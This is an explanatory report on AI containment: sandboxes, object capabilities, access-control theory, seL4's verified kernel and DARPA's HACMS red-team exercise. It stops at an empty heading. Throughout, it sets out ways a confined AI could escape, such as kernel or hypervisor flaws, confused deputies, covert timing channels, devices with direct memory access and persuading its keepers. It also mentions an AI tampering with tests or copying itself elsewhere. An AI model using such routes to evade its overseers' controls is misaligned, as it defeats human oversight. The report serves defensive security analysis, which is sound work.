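# Whether capable AI systems could defeat digital sandboxes and cryptographic limits on their access

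## The containment claim and what it depends on

AI containment means keeping an AI system's effects within chosen limits by restricting its access, whatever its goals are. Writers on AI safety often call this practice "boxing". The main tool is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the software inside it can reach. Bloom and Multicore describe two challenges in *AI Boxing (Containment)*: stopping the AI from interacting with the world, and stopping it from persuading its keepers to let it out. The first has produced a long dispute about whether a sandbox built by people could hold a program that is much better than people at finding software flaws.

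In *Uphold Voluntarism*, Mark Miller and his co-authors give the main reason for thinking a digital sandbox could contain a capable AI. They write that a large enough force can breach any physical wall, whereas in the digital realm "perfect boundaries are cheap and plentiful". Modern processors keep one program's memory separate from another's, and if that mechanism is correct, no amount of effort or intelligence will get a program past it, just as no skill at arithmetic will find a factor of a prime number other than 1 and itself. But they call today's software "insecurable", and they concede that nobody who builds a perfect system can ever be certain of having done so.

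In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers won't keep the AI in a box, and that it wouldn't work if they did. These two claims need different evidence.

### Sandboxes and their flaws

A sandbox's strength depends mostly on how much software and hardware must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base, and they generally want it small.

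The weakest common boundary is the one around an ordinary process, a single running program. The processor and the kernel (the core of the operating system) give each process its own region of memory. To open a file or send data over a network, the process has to call the kernel, which checks the usually broad permissions of the account that started the program.

A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives their own files and network connections and prevents from seeing programs outside the group. Developers use many containers because they start quickly and use few resources. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a single kernel flaw can compromise all of them. The Linux kernel's source code runs to tens of millions of lines, though any one machine uses only part of it.

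A virtual machine runs a program on its own kernel inside a simulated computer. Another program, the hypervisor, simulates the hardware beneath that kernel or shares out the real hardware. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel still needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor, to get outside the virtual machine. Hypervisors tend to be smaller than general-purpose kernels and to accept fewer kinds of request, so engineers usually trust them more.

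An "air-gapped" computer has no network link, and a flaw in its software cannot add a physical connection. Information can still get in or out through what people carry and through physical effects such as radio emissions. Developers can also nest these boundaries, for instance by running a container inside a virtual machine on an air-gapped computer.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program's code, design or settings that lets someone make the program do something its builders meant to prevent. In a classic case, a program sets aside room for a hundred characters but doesn't check how many arrive, so any extra characters overwrite adjacent memory. Large programs contain many vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, so the safety of an ordinary sandbox depends partly on how hard people look for them. An AI with unusual skill can search faster and more thoroughly than people do, but it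 would find nothing in a program with no vulnerabilities.

Miller and his co-authors argue that software has so many vulnerabilities, even if perfect boundaries are easy to build, because people want programs to cooperate. Modern software consists of components by different authors that constantly make requests of one another, and every such request needs a hole in a boundary. Without a disciplined way of making these holes, they argue, software ends up with a tangle of vulnerabilities that nobody understands until it is too late.

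AI researchers use "capability" to mean a skill, while security engineers use it to mean a kind of permission. In this report, *ability* means what an AI system is skilled enough to do, and *object capability* means an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use.

An AI system's ability to escape is also different from its inclination to try. It might be able to leave its sandbox and never try, or it might try repeatedly and fail. Containment is meant to work whatever the system's inclination, so it appeals to people who doubt that anyone can yet verify an AI system's goals. A year without escapes is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure if nothing inside was trying to get out. If researchers instruct a model to break out and it succeeds, they have shown that it is able to escape, but not whether it would have tried unasked.

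### From Lampson's confinement problem to AI

Computer scientists studied this problem decades before any AI system was capable enough to need confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. He thought the problem of keeping the service away from data it should not access was largely solved. He worried about the data the customer had to give the service, which it might secretly pass to its owner. He defined confining a program as ensuring that it cannot transmit information to any other program except the one that called it.

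In Lampson's examples, the service might leak the data by saving it in a file that the service's owner can read later, or by encoding a few bits of it in the bill for its work. It might also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that the designers did not intend for communication.

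Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would guarantee confinement. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical, since even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, roughly what engineers now call the kernel. He therefore allowed calls to programs that are either confined as well or trusted. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and it is trustworthy only if it blocks every channel, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious activity. Lampson argued that this was possible, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in a system that was at all complex. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he offered the less demanding option of limiting the rate of leakage.

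In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that a system could close the storage and billing routes with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

Much of the later argument about AI already appears in this exchange. Total isolation works but is unusable in practice, and any workable compromise depends on a component that has to be trusted. One large difference is the caller, whom Lampson exempted from his definition and treated as a safe recipient of whatever the program returned. With an AI system, the caller is typically a person who reads the answers and acts on them, and the system may be able to escape through that person.

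In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the AI version of the problem as the "leakproof singularity", in which machine intelligence would grow past the human level inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape. He thought this ideal was unattainable for a superintelligence, because merely observing the simulation lets information out, but he still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined the task as the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol that might delay harm. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, traces the problem back to Lampson. He considers long-term secure confinement unlikely but hopes to gain researchers a little time.

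Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) drew up guidelines for sandboxes meant to withstand information leaks, manipulation of staff and cyberattacks from inside. Their 2016 survey had warned that testing an AI of human level or above might itself be unsafe, since some goals would give it reason to tamper with the test or copy itself elsewhere. Most researchers writing on the subject doubt that a box could hold a superintelligence indefinitely, and *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* uses the theory of computation to argue more strongly that total containment is impossible in principle.

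### The claim as a conjunction

The strong containment claim is that a program of any ability, with any goals, will stay within the access that people gave it. It is really several claims joined by "and":

1. People grant the program little authority. Authority is everything a program can cause to happen, directly or through other programs that act for it. An AI system in a flawless sandbox with a working email account has a great deal of it.
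2. The enforcing software is correct. This covers the kernel, the hypervisor and anything else that decides whether to allow a request. A single usable mistake is enough to make the assumption false.
3. The hardware behaves as the software's designers modelled it. Even a proof that the software is right takes this for granted. Miller and his co-authors point out that virtually all computer security assumes that nobody corrupted the chips before they left the factory, and that nobody can be certain of it.
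4. The cryptography holds and its keys stay secret. Many systems grant access only to whoever holds a secret key or presents a valid digital signature. An unbreakable cipher is no protection once the key is in the wrong hands, so this is two assumptions in one.
5. Neither the outputs nor the people undo the rest. Somebody reads what the AI system writes, perhaps runs its code or builds what it designs, and somebody has the authority to open the sandbox.

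Not every design depends on all five assumptions. A disconnected machine with no keys on it, for example, may depend little on cryptography. But if a design does rely on an assumption and that assumption is false, the strong claim fails, even if the others hold. To escape, the AI system would still have to find the failure, be able to use it and be inclined to do so.

The five assumptions together can be less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each has a 5% chance of being false and the failures are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If the failures are not independent, the chance is between 75%, when no two ever coincide, and 95%, when they always do. Nobody knows the real probabilities, which would depend on both the system and the AI, since a more capable AI could find failures that a less capable one would miss.

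It also matters which sandbox failed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the limits developers place on AI-run code are "regularly broken", and they cite, among other papers, one from 2024 that reported 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for connecting language models to other software. That is good evidence that the second assumption was false of those frameworks, but poor evidence about a small kernel with a computer-checked proof of correctness, which is a different kind of software. Conversely, a well-built sandbox in a laboratory does nothing to contain an AI system that a company runs in an ordinary container.

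Older examples need similar care. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already defeated the safeguards optimists rely on. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010, got past an air gap, and human manipulation gets past both cryptography and rooms shielded against radio signals. These examples are fair, but Stuxnet is widely thought to have crossed the gap on removable drives that people carried in, after which it used flaws in ordinary commercial software. Manipulating someone who holds a key also does not break the cipher itself. These cases count heavily against the fifth assumption, and against the second for ordinary software, but they do not show that the cryptography failed.

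The most general argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make would hold even if software, hardware and cryptography were perfect. They say that an AI on a computer buried under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. To get new technology out of it, someone has to carry out instructions that she does not fully understand, and she then acts as the AI's arms and legs. If this is right, the first and fifth assumptions cannot both hold for any AI system worth building. The argument seems strongest for inventions that nobody can inspect and weakest for answers that a simple program can check, such as a mathematical proof, so how widely it applies depends on how much of what people want from such systems can be checked this way.

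Their other answer is that developers won't use a box. AI companies train their models on internet-connected computers, let them run arbitrary code, and sell products that read the customer's email, because access makes the products more useful and profitable. These practices bear on whether a strong sandbox would be in place when it was needed, not on whether one is possible, and on this point their case looks much harder to answer.

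Some defenders of containment argue for something weaker than the strong claim. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* summarises a report that Vermeer and Heitzenrater wrote for the research organisation RAND. They grant that "perfect containment may never exist", and propose safeguards based on limits of computation, information theory and physics that would bind even a superintelligence. Each layer would force the attacker to use time, computation or energy and raise the chance that someone notices. This version can survive a false assumption, since a breach of one layer need not defeat the others, but it requires defenders who are watching and have time to respond. According to the forum post, they may not have that time, because RAND's approach calls for repeated re-evaluation of the defences, which could take years, and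 AI systems might improve faster than that.

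## Object capabilities as a way to limit what a program can do

Containment depends on giving a program little authority, but on an ordinary computer people usually give it a great deal without noticing. The kernel mostly checks only the permissions of the user's account, so a program can do nearly anything its user can. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, give the example of Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save its state in one file, but it could also search the user's email for information to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. They blame the system's whole approach to access control rather than a bug in the usual sense, because the operating system works as specified. An AI agent run this way may not need to escape a sandbox, because it already has its user's permissions.

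Object capabilities are tokens that each give a program access to a specific resource. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) explains them with the example of a word processor. At present, when a user picks a document, the operating system gives the word processor the document's name, and the word processor sends the name back with a request to open the file. It could send a different name instead, because the operating system checks only whether the user may open the file. With object capabilities, the word processor starts with no access to files, devices or networks. The user picks a document in the same way as before, but the operating system then opens it and gives the word processor a token for that file alone. The program could still ruin the document, but it couldn't send it anywhere without a token for the network.

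The token is an object capability because it both names the file and permits its use. Giving a program only the tokens its task needs follows the principle of least authority. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, `cp`, receives two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. For the second, `cat`, the user's command shell can open both files beforehand and pass on two handles, which are all the job requires. Current systems support both styles, but they still let `cat` use the rest of the user's permissions, so even a careful user can't limit it to those two handles.

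Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, then at MIT, described the underlying mechanism in 1966. In their design, the supervisor keeps a numbered list for each computation. Each entry points to one thing, such as a block of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read it but not change it. A program uses an entry by giving its number, and it can change the list only through the supervisor. If it gives the number 9 and its list has eight entries, the request fails. Entry 3 in one program's list is unrelated to entry 3 in another's. Greater intelligence gives a program no advantage here, because there is no secret to guess.

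Some programming languages enforce the same rule inside a single program, with a reference to an object serving as the token. This works only if the language prevents code from inventing references. C++ doesn't, because it lets a programmer turn any number into a memory address.

### How a program acquires tokens

A program in an object-capability system can come to hold a token in only four ways:

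- Initial conditions: the program already held the token when the system started.
- Creation: the program makes a new file or program and receives the only token to it.
- Endowment: whoever creates the program gives it, at that moment, some of the tokens that the creator holds.
- Introduction: a program that holds tokens to two others sends one of them a message that includes a token to the other.

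A program cannot get a token by asking for something by name. Miller and Shapiro sum up the rules for getting tokens as "only connectivity begets connectivity". A program can introduce two others only if it already holds tokens for both, so an introduction can link only programs that some chain of tokens already linked. If no such chain connects two groups of programs, they stay separate however long they run and whatever their code does.

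Object capabilities can limit a program's authority, which is harder to assess than its permissions. A program with no permission to read a file can still learn its contents if another program reads the file and passes the text on. Whether this will happen depends on how both programs behave, which nobody can predict in general. But programs can send messages only by using tokens, so an analyst can trace every connection and assume the worst about every program on the way. Miller and Shapiro describe the answer to whether a program could gain some authority as either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The "no" holds for any code the program might run, so an analyst can use this method to contain an AI agent without estimating how intelligent it is.

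Suppose that an AI agent holds three tokens. One lets it read a folder of documents, one lets it write to a results file, and one lets it send requests to a helper program. The helper holds two tokens of its own, one for a customer database and one for a mail service. To find the most that the agent can reach, start with the agent alone, add everything to which a member of the set holds a token, and repeat until the set stops growing:

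R₀ = {agent}

R₁ = {agent, documents, results file, helper}

R₂ = {agent, documents, results file, helper, customer database, mail service}

Another round adds nothing, because the database and the mail service hold no tokens. The agent can therefore reach at most five things besides itself, although it holds tokens to only three. In the worst case, the helper passes both of its tokens to the agent or does whatever the agent requests, and the agent can then mail out the documents and the customer records.

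If the designer removes the helper's token to the mail service, the agent can reach four of the five things. It may still be able to read the customer records through the helper, but it can't mail them to anyone. If the designer instead removes only the agent's token to the helper, the search stops after one round with just the documents and the results file, and the other three things are out of reach.

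The calculation assumes that no program outside the set passes anything to a program inside it. The program that launched the agent probably holds a token to it, as well as tokens to many other things, and could pass any of those to the agent. If the analyst includes the launcher in the search, the limit becomes nearly worthless, so in practice somebody has to trust the launcher. The tracing also covers only what happens on the computer. It can show that the agent can reach the mail service, but not what a person will do after reading the mail. Miller and Shapiro also state that their model ignores covert channels.

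The calculation is too pessimistic in other respects. For example, the helper might be a short program that can send only the fixed message "task finished". An analyst who has checked its code can conclude that the agent cannot mail out the documents' text, even with all the tokens in place. Miller and Shapiro argue that programmers have long used simple programs like this to limit complex and untrusted ones, and that formal analyses went wrong by treating every program as hostile. The drawback is that the helper's code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

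Only the holder of a token can discard it, so taking one back from a running program also requires a small trusted program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a solution that David Redell published in 1974. The owner of a file gives out a token for a forwarder, which passes messages to the file until the owner tells it to stop. Anyone the recipient has shared the token with loses access at the same moment, because the token only gave access to the forwarder.

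### Deciding where a right can spread

Tracing works because the rules for passing tokens are so restrictive. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether the same kind of prediction was possible for access rules in general. They modelled a computer's protections as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and cells listing rights such as "read" or "own". The rules are a finite set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns.

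In this model, a right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak. An owner who shares a file also leaks a right in this sense, so Harrison and colleagues suggest first deleting from the table the owner and anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on.

They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every set of rules and every starting table. The proof constructs a table that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation. Rows stand for the cells of the machine's tape, rights stand for the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state, and each command makes the same change the machine would. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether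 that will happen.

Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable but not easy. Harrison and colleagues showed that even if the rules never create anything new, the question is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They thought the time needed therefore probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, reached a much more encouraging answer for one particular set of rules, the take-grant model. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a linear-time result as early as 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, writes that researchers developed the model in response to that proof. It represents a system as points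 joined by arrows, and each arrow carries a label that lists the rights one point has over another. There are four rules:

- Take: if x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has over z.
- Grant: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- Create: x can make a new point and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up rights that it has over y.

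When every point is an active program, p can eventually obtain a given right over q if and only if some program already has that right and a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows links p to that program. The arrows can point either way, because two cooperating programs can get around an arrow that points the wrong way by creating a new object and passing the right through it. The conditions are more complicated when some points are passive, like files. In both cases, an algorithm can check the conditions in time proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows.

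Snyder also worked out the smallest number of programs that would have to take part in any given transfer. This is relevant to anyone who runs many AI agents on one machine, because it shows how many programs would have to collude to cause a leak.

Object-capability systems don't follow the take-grant rules exactly. For instance, a program can't take a token from another program unless that program cooperates. But the analyst does the same kind of tracing. The contrast between the two results matters for containment because the designer of a sandbox chooses the rules. Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take the 1976 paper to mean that safety is never decidable. By their account, it shows that people can design undecidable rules, and that doing so is "depressingly easy". Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage anyone trying to verify an operating system,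 who would just have to consider restricted or individual cases.

A similar reply applies to *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, which relies on the fact that no algorithm can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Tracing tokens doesn't require that prediction, because it finds what a program could reach no matter what it did. It doesn't show whether an agent will do harm with what it can reach, and the undecidability argument still applies to that question.

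### Boebert's objection

Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that a system that relied on tokens alone could not keep secrets from spreading. Miller and colleagues write that his paper had "tremendous influence" and that others cited it as evidence that such systems cannot confine programs at all.

Boebert considered a computer that has a secret level and a public level and follows two rules that armed forces and governments use. A program may read only what is at or below its own level and write only to what is at or above it, which stops information from moving down. A program at the secret level therefore gets a token to read public memory but none to write there, while a program at the public level gets tokens for both. In Boebert's scenario, the public program stores its writing token in public memory. The secret program reads the token and can then copy secrets into public memory.

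Miller and colleagues accept that this follows for the system Boebert described. But Boebert assumed that a program can send tokens wherever it can send data, and in most object-capability systems it can't. The kernel stores tokens apart from data and has separate operations for reading and writing them. The designer can then let data cross between the levels as the two rules permit, but block all tokens. The public program can't leave its token where the secret program could pick it up. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal verification from 2000, by Shapiro and Samuel Weber, that any system with separate controls on tokens and data can enforce confinement.

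Jerry Leichter, quoted in a mailing-list post by Frantz (2015), called *Capability Myths Demolished* "a nice piece of work" but felt that it cheated a bit by answering objections with extensions to the original model. That complaint seems weak for confinement, since the 1966 design already kept tokens in a separate list. However, Miller and colleagues acknowledge that Boebert's conclusion still holds for any system in which a token is just a string of bits.

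### The confused deputy

In Boebert's scenario a program obtains a token it should not have, but *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure in which no program gained any new access. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file a customer named, and one day a customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

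Hardy could not blame any line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Blocking all debugging output to that directory would have blocked legitimate requests, and checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The staff added an instruction that let a program specify whether it was using the customer's authority or its own, but they soon found programs that needed more than two kinds of authority. The conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

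He calls the compiler a deputy because it acted for two parties, and confused because it couldn't keep their permissions apart. With object capabilities, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply another for the file that should receive it. The customer could still type the billing file's name, but couldn't supply a token for it, because only someone with access to the file has one to give.

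Confused deputies are common in modern software. Habitat Chronicles estimates that they account for five to eight of the ten entries on a well-known list of web security risks, depending on how one counts. A confined AI agent can exploit one without breaking out of its confinement. The helper in the earlier example would be a confused deputy if it opened any file the agent named. An agent doesn't need exceptional skill to exploit one, though a skilled agent would presumably find more of them.

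Object capabilities make such mistakes easier to avoid but don't rule them out. Miller and colleagues note that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. A deputy that holds several tokens can still use the wrong one, for example if it tries each in turn until one works.

### The argument from perfect boundaries

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann base much of their case for digital security on object capabilities. They write that perfect boundaries are plentiful and easy to create, referring to the separation of programs in a processor's memory and the protection of objects in well-designed programming languages. They are slightly more cautious about modern cryptography, which they call "close enough to perfect". They also think software needs such boundaries more than buildings do. A burglar has to spend time and effort on every house, but malware,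 once written, can be used on another victim with almost no extra effort. They therefore expect attackers to exploit any usable vulnerability eventually, and think that making attacks somewhat harder is not enough.

They attach two large caveats to this. The first is that a secure system, like a mathematical proof, may well be perfect, but nobody can be sure of it. The person who checks a proof can make a mistake, the checking software can have a bug, and people can misunderstand what the proof means. In the theory of access control, for example, Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* identified two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a secondary proof about very simple systems. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either before. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann recommend gathering different kinds of evidence. Their main example is seL4, a small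 kernel that uses object capabilities, has a computer-checked proof of correctness and has also withstood a team of expert attackers.

The other caveat is about the holes people make in boundaries so that programs can cooperate. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann compare a request to sending a parcel. A customer who gives the courier her house keys so that he can collect the parcel risks everything in the house, whereas she risks only the parcel if she hands it to him. Least authority removes the unnecessary risk, but any delegation carries some risk, as the courier may still lose the parcel. They conclude that "we cannot hope for perfect safety in general", which is much more modest than the remark about perfect boundaries.

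Proponents of object capabilities hope to reduce risk greatly by applying least authority at every scale, from whole machines down to the parts of a single program. If each scale removed a ninth of the remaining risk, for example, (8/9)ⁿ of it would be left after n scales, or about 31% after ten and 9% after twenty. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real quantities. Older software also limits the approach, because a designer can put an old program in a sandbox to protect everything outside it but can't make the program any safer inside.

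Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) gave an earlier version of the argument in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They wrote that most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s and would be adequate if society could rebuild its computers on them, which they considered very hard. They were more interested in protecting everyone else's computers than in confining one AI system. They argued that even if the first AI to surpass people could not escape confinement, knowledge of how to build such systems would spread quickly, and somebody would release one that was limited only by the defences of the systems it encountered.

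Object capabilities let a designer calculate how much authority a program has instead of guessing. But the calculation is only right if the software that enforces the limits is correct, because a program that found a way to alter its own list of tokens could give itself access to anything.

### Tokens that leave the machine

On a single computer, one kernel can protect every token. Two computers on a network don't share a kernel, so a program on one can use a token for a resource on the other only if the token can be sent between them as data.

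One solution is to make the token a long secret number, which Miller and colleagues call a password capability. The machine that holds the resource gives access to anyone who presents it. Another solution is a signed certificate, which states what the resource is and what the holder may do with it. The issuer adds a digital signature, a number that only someone with the issuer's private key can compute but anyone can check with the matching public key. If the holder alters the certificate, the signature check fails. Both are forms of cryptographic authorisation.

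Tokens of this kind are harder to track. A program can send a secret number or a certificate to anyone it can send data to, so Boebert's conclusion applies unless the designer adds protections, as some have. To find out how far an agent's authority could spread, an analyst would have to trace every route for information as well as every token. Miller and Shapiro describe a programming language called E that links machines in this way, and they say it offers somewhat weaker properties between machines than are possible within one.

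A program's intelligence also affects what data it can access. Miller and Shapiro point out that knowledge limits access to data, whatever permissions a program has. If a program can work out which number it wants, it has that number, whether this is 3 or somebody's private key. Guessing is impractical if the number is long enough. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible 128-bit numbers, so the average search would take about five billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. An AI system would need to steal the number, or find a mathematical shortcut to deriving a private key or forging a signature.

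## What a proof of the enforcing software establishes

Tracing tokens gives the right answer only if the kernel is correct. Engineers usually check a kernel by testing it, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, and a capable AI might find others. Formal verification can cover every situation. People write a specification, which is a mathematical description of what the kernel may do, and prove that the kernel never does anything else. A computer checks each step of the proof.

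The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which uses object capabilities. It is a microkernel, meaning that it does only the few jobs that need full control of the processor, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages, and leaves file storage, networking and most other services to ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 of the lines of C with a proof of about 200,000 lines. Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years.

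### What the seL4 team proved

The team finished its first proof, of functional correctness, in 2009. It shows that the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes, which rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. But a kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification let programs interfere with one another, so the team then proved that the specification itself has certain security properties. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the results fit together.

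In 2011 the team proved integrity, meaning that no program can change data unless the system's access policy allows it. The policy records what kinds of access each program has to the others. The team also proved that no program can gain more authority than the policy predicts, however the system develops. This proof gives a working kernel the kind of guarantee that the take-grant model gives an abstract system. In 2013 the team proved confidentiality, meaning that no program can learn about another without permission.

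*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) gives an example in which one program's only access to another is a token for sending it messages. If the first program is an AI agent and the second is a helper, the agent can change at most its own state, the helper's message buffer and the kernel's record of what the helper is doing, such as waiting for a message. Like the tracing of tokens, the theorem holds for any code the agent might run, but it doesn't cover what the helper does after reading the message.

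### From specification to machine code

A processor runs neither the specification nor the C code. It runs machine code, which another program, the compiler, produces from the C. The seL4 proofs therefore form a chain. If B(x) stands for the set of all behaviours possible at level x, the chain shows that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(detailed design) ⊆ B(specification)

Each level can do only what the level to its right permits, so if the rightmost level permits no behaviour that violates integrity, the leftmost level cannot violate it either. Confidentiality needs extra care because, where a specification permits either of two actions, a program could choose between them according to a secret and so reveal it while staying within the specification. A specification meant to support a confidentiality proof has to settle such choices.

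Until 2013 the team had to assume that the compiler translated the C code correctly. They then added the last part of the proof by building an automatic tool that proves the machine code matches the C, so a compiler error can no longer go unnoticed. The tool relies partly on software that the team considers less trustworthy than Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the rest of the proof. It also covers only some types of processor.

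The security theorems also apply only to a system that is set up correctly. According to the seL4 project, programs that are supposed to be isolated must not have write access to each other, and confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. Mistakes are easy to make, because a system as complex as a drone's can contain tens of thousands of tokens and other kernel objects. The team wrote software that generates the set-up from a diagram of the system and proves that the two match. In 2018, however, their proof about the program that carries out the set-up covered only a precise model of that program, not its code.

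### What the proofs take for granted

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines in the version for ARM processors have to be correct. They mostly handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to the hardware.
- Start-up code: about 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into its initial state. The proof begins after they have finished.
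- Hardware: the chips have to work as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with them.
- Hardware management: the kernel has to manage the processor's caches correctly. These hold copies of recently used data and memory addresses.
- Virtual memory: this is the mechanism that keeps programs' memory apart, and the proof covers the kernel's use of it for that purpose. But the mechanism also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The team worked out by hand which conditions make this safe, and the proof checker can't tell whether they missed one.
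- Devices with direct memory access: some devices read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that the machine has none or that they behave.
- Unmodelled channels: the confidentiality proof covers places inside the kernel where one program could leave information for another. It doesn't cover timing channels like the one Lampson described.

The team also has to assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked this proof correctly. They consider both assumptions far safer than anything on the list, and a separate small program can recheck the proof.

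The assumption about devices is a problem for AI because large models usually run on graphics processors that access memory directly. A designer could verify the software that controls these processors, or add hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach. The designer could also run the model on a separate machine and use seL4 to confine only the programs the model operates, but the model's machine would then need its own protection.

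Judging by the seL4 project's record of defects, an attacker should look outside the verified code. Nobody has found a functional correctness defect in that code since 2009, though it has been tested and used throughout. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in its assumptions about hardware and compilers. It also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as those for several processor cores or for Intel's virtual-machine features. Servers that run AI systems generally have many cores, so a company that put seL4 on one might well be using a version the proofs don't cover.

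### The HACMS red-team exercise

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach against skilled attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which Fisher describes in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A "red team" of professional security testers attacked both aircraft at the start and again after each of three 18-month phases. The testers had the source code and documentation, and they attended design meetings.

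At the start, the red team easily took remote control of both aircraft. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the helicopter's original software withstood the red team for less than an hour. The engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the separate flight computer. They installed seL4 on it and divided the other software into compartments. They put the security-critical code in one part of the system and ran the camera software on ordinary Linux in a virtual machine. They expected the virtual machine to have vulnerabilities, so they gave the red team full administrator control of it, as if an attack had already succeeded.

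The red team could not disrupt the rebuilt aircraft from there. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while hostile camera software and a compromised maintenance device attacked it. The attacks disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flight. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team found no isolation failures in the formally verified components and called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack". Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported that hackers at the DEF CON security conference had also failed to defeat the quadcopter.

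HACMS is unusually relevant to AI containment because the hostile code had complete control of its own compartment and the attackers knew the whole design. But the engineers changed much more than the kernel, including rewriting critical code in a language that prevents many memory errors, so the result can't be attributed to seL4 alone. The exercise was also limited in scope. The designers assumed that the cryptography was strong, treated radio jamming as unavoidable and had no straightforward answer to an attacker who stole an authorised user's identity. Because the attackers were people with limited time, their failure is modest evidence about a much more capable attacker, for whom the proofs matter more than the test.

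The rebuild also showed that security depends heavily on where designers place the boundaries. As a first step, the engineers moved all of the mission computer's existing software into a single virtual machine on seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes this step as adding no security by itself, because everything worth protecting was still in the same compartment as the vulnerable code. The security came from splitting up the software and restricting the connections between the parts. Similarly, if an AI agent shared a virtual machine with a company's passwords, even a very good kernel would not by itself protect the passwords from the agent.

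A verified kernel can sometimes confine existing software without the software being rewritten. Collins Aerospace (2025) took its software for coordinating several drones and ran it unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. In a simulation that included real hardware, the software completed a surveillance mission while seL4 controlled all its inputs and outputs.

### The undecidability argument

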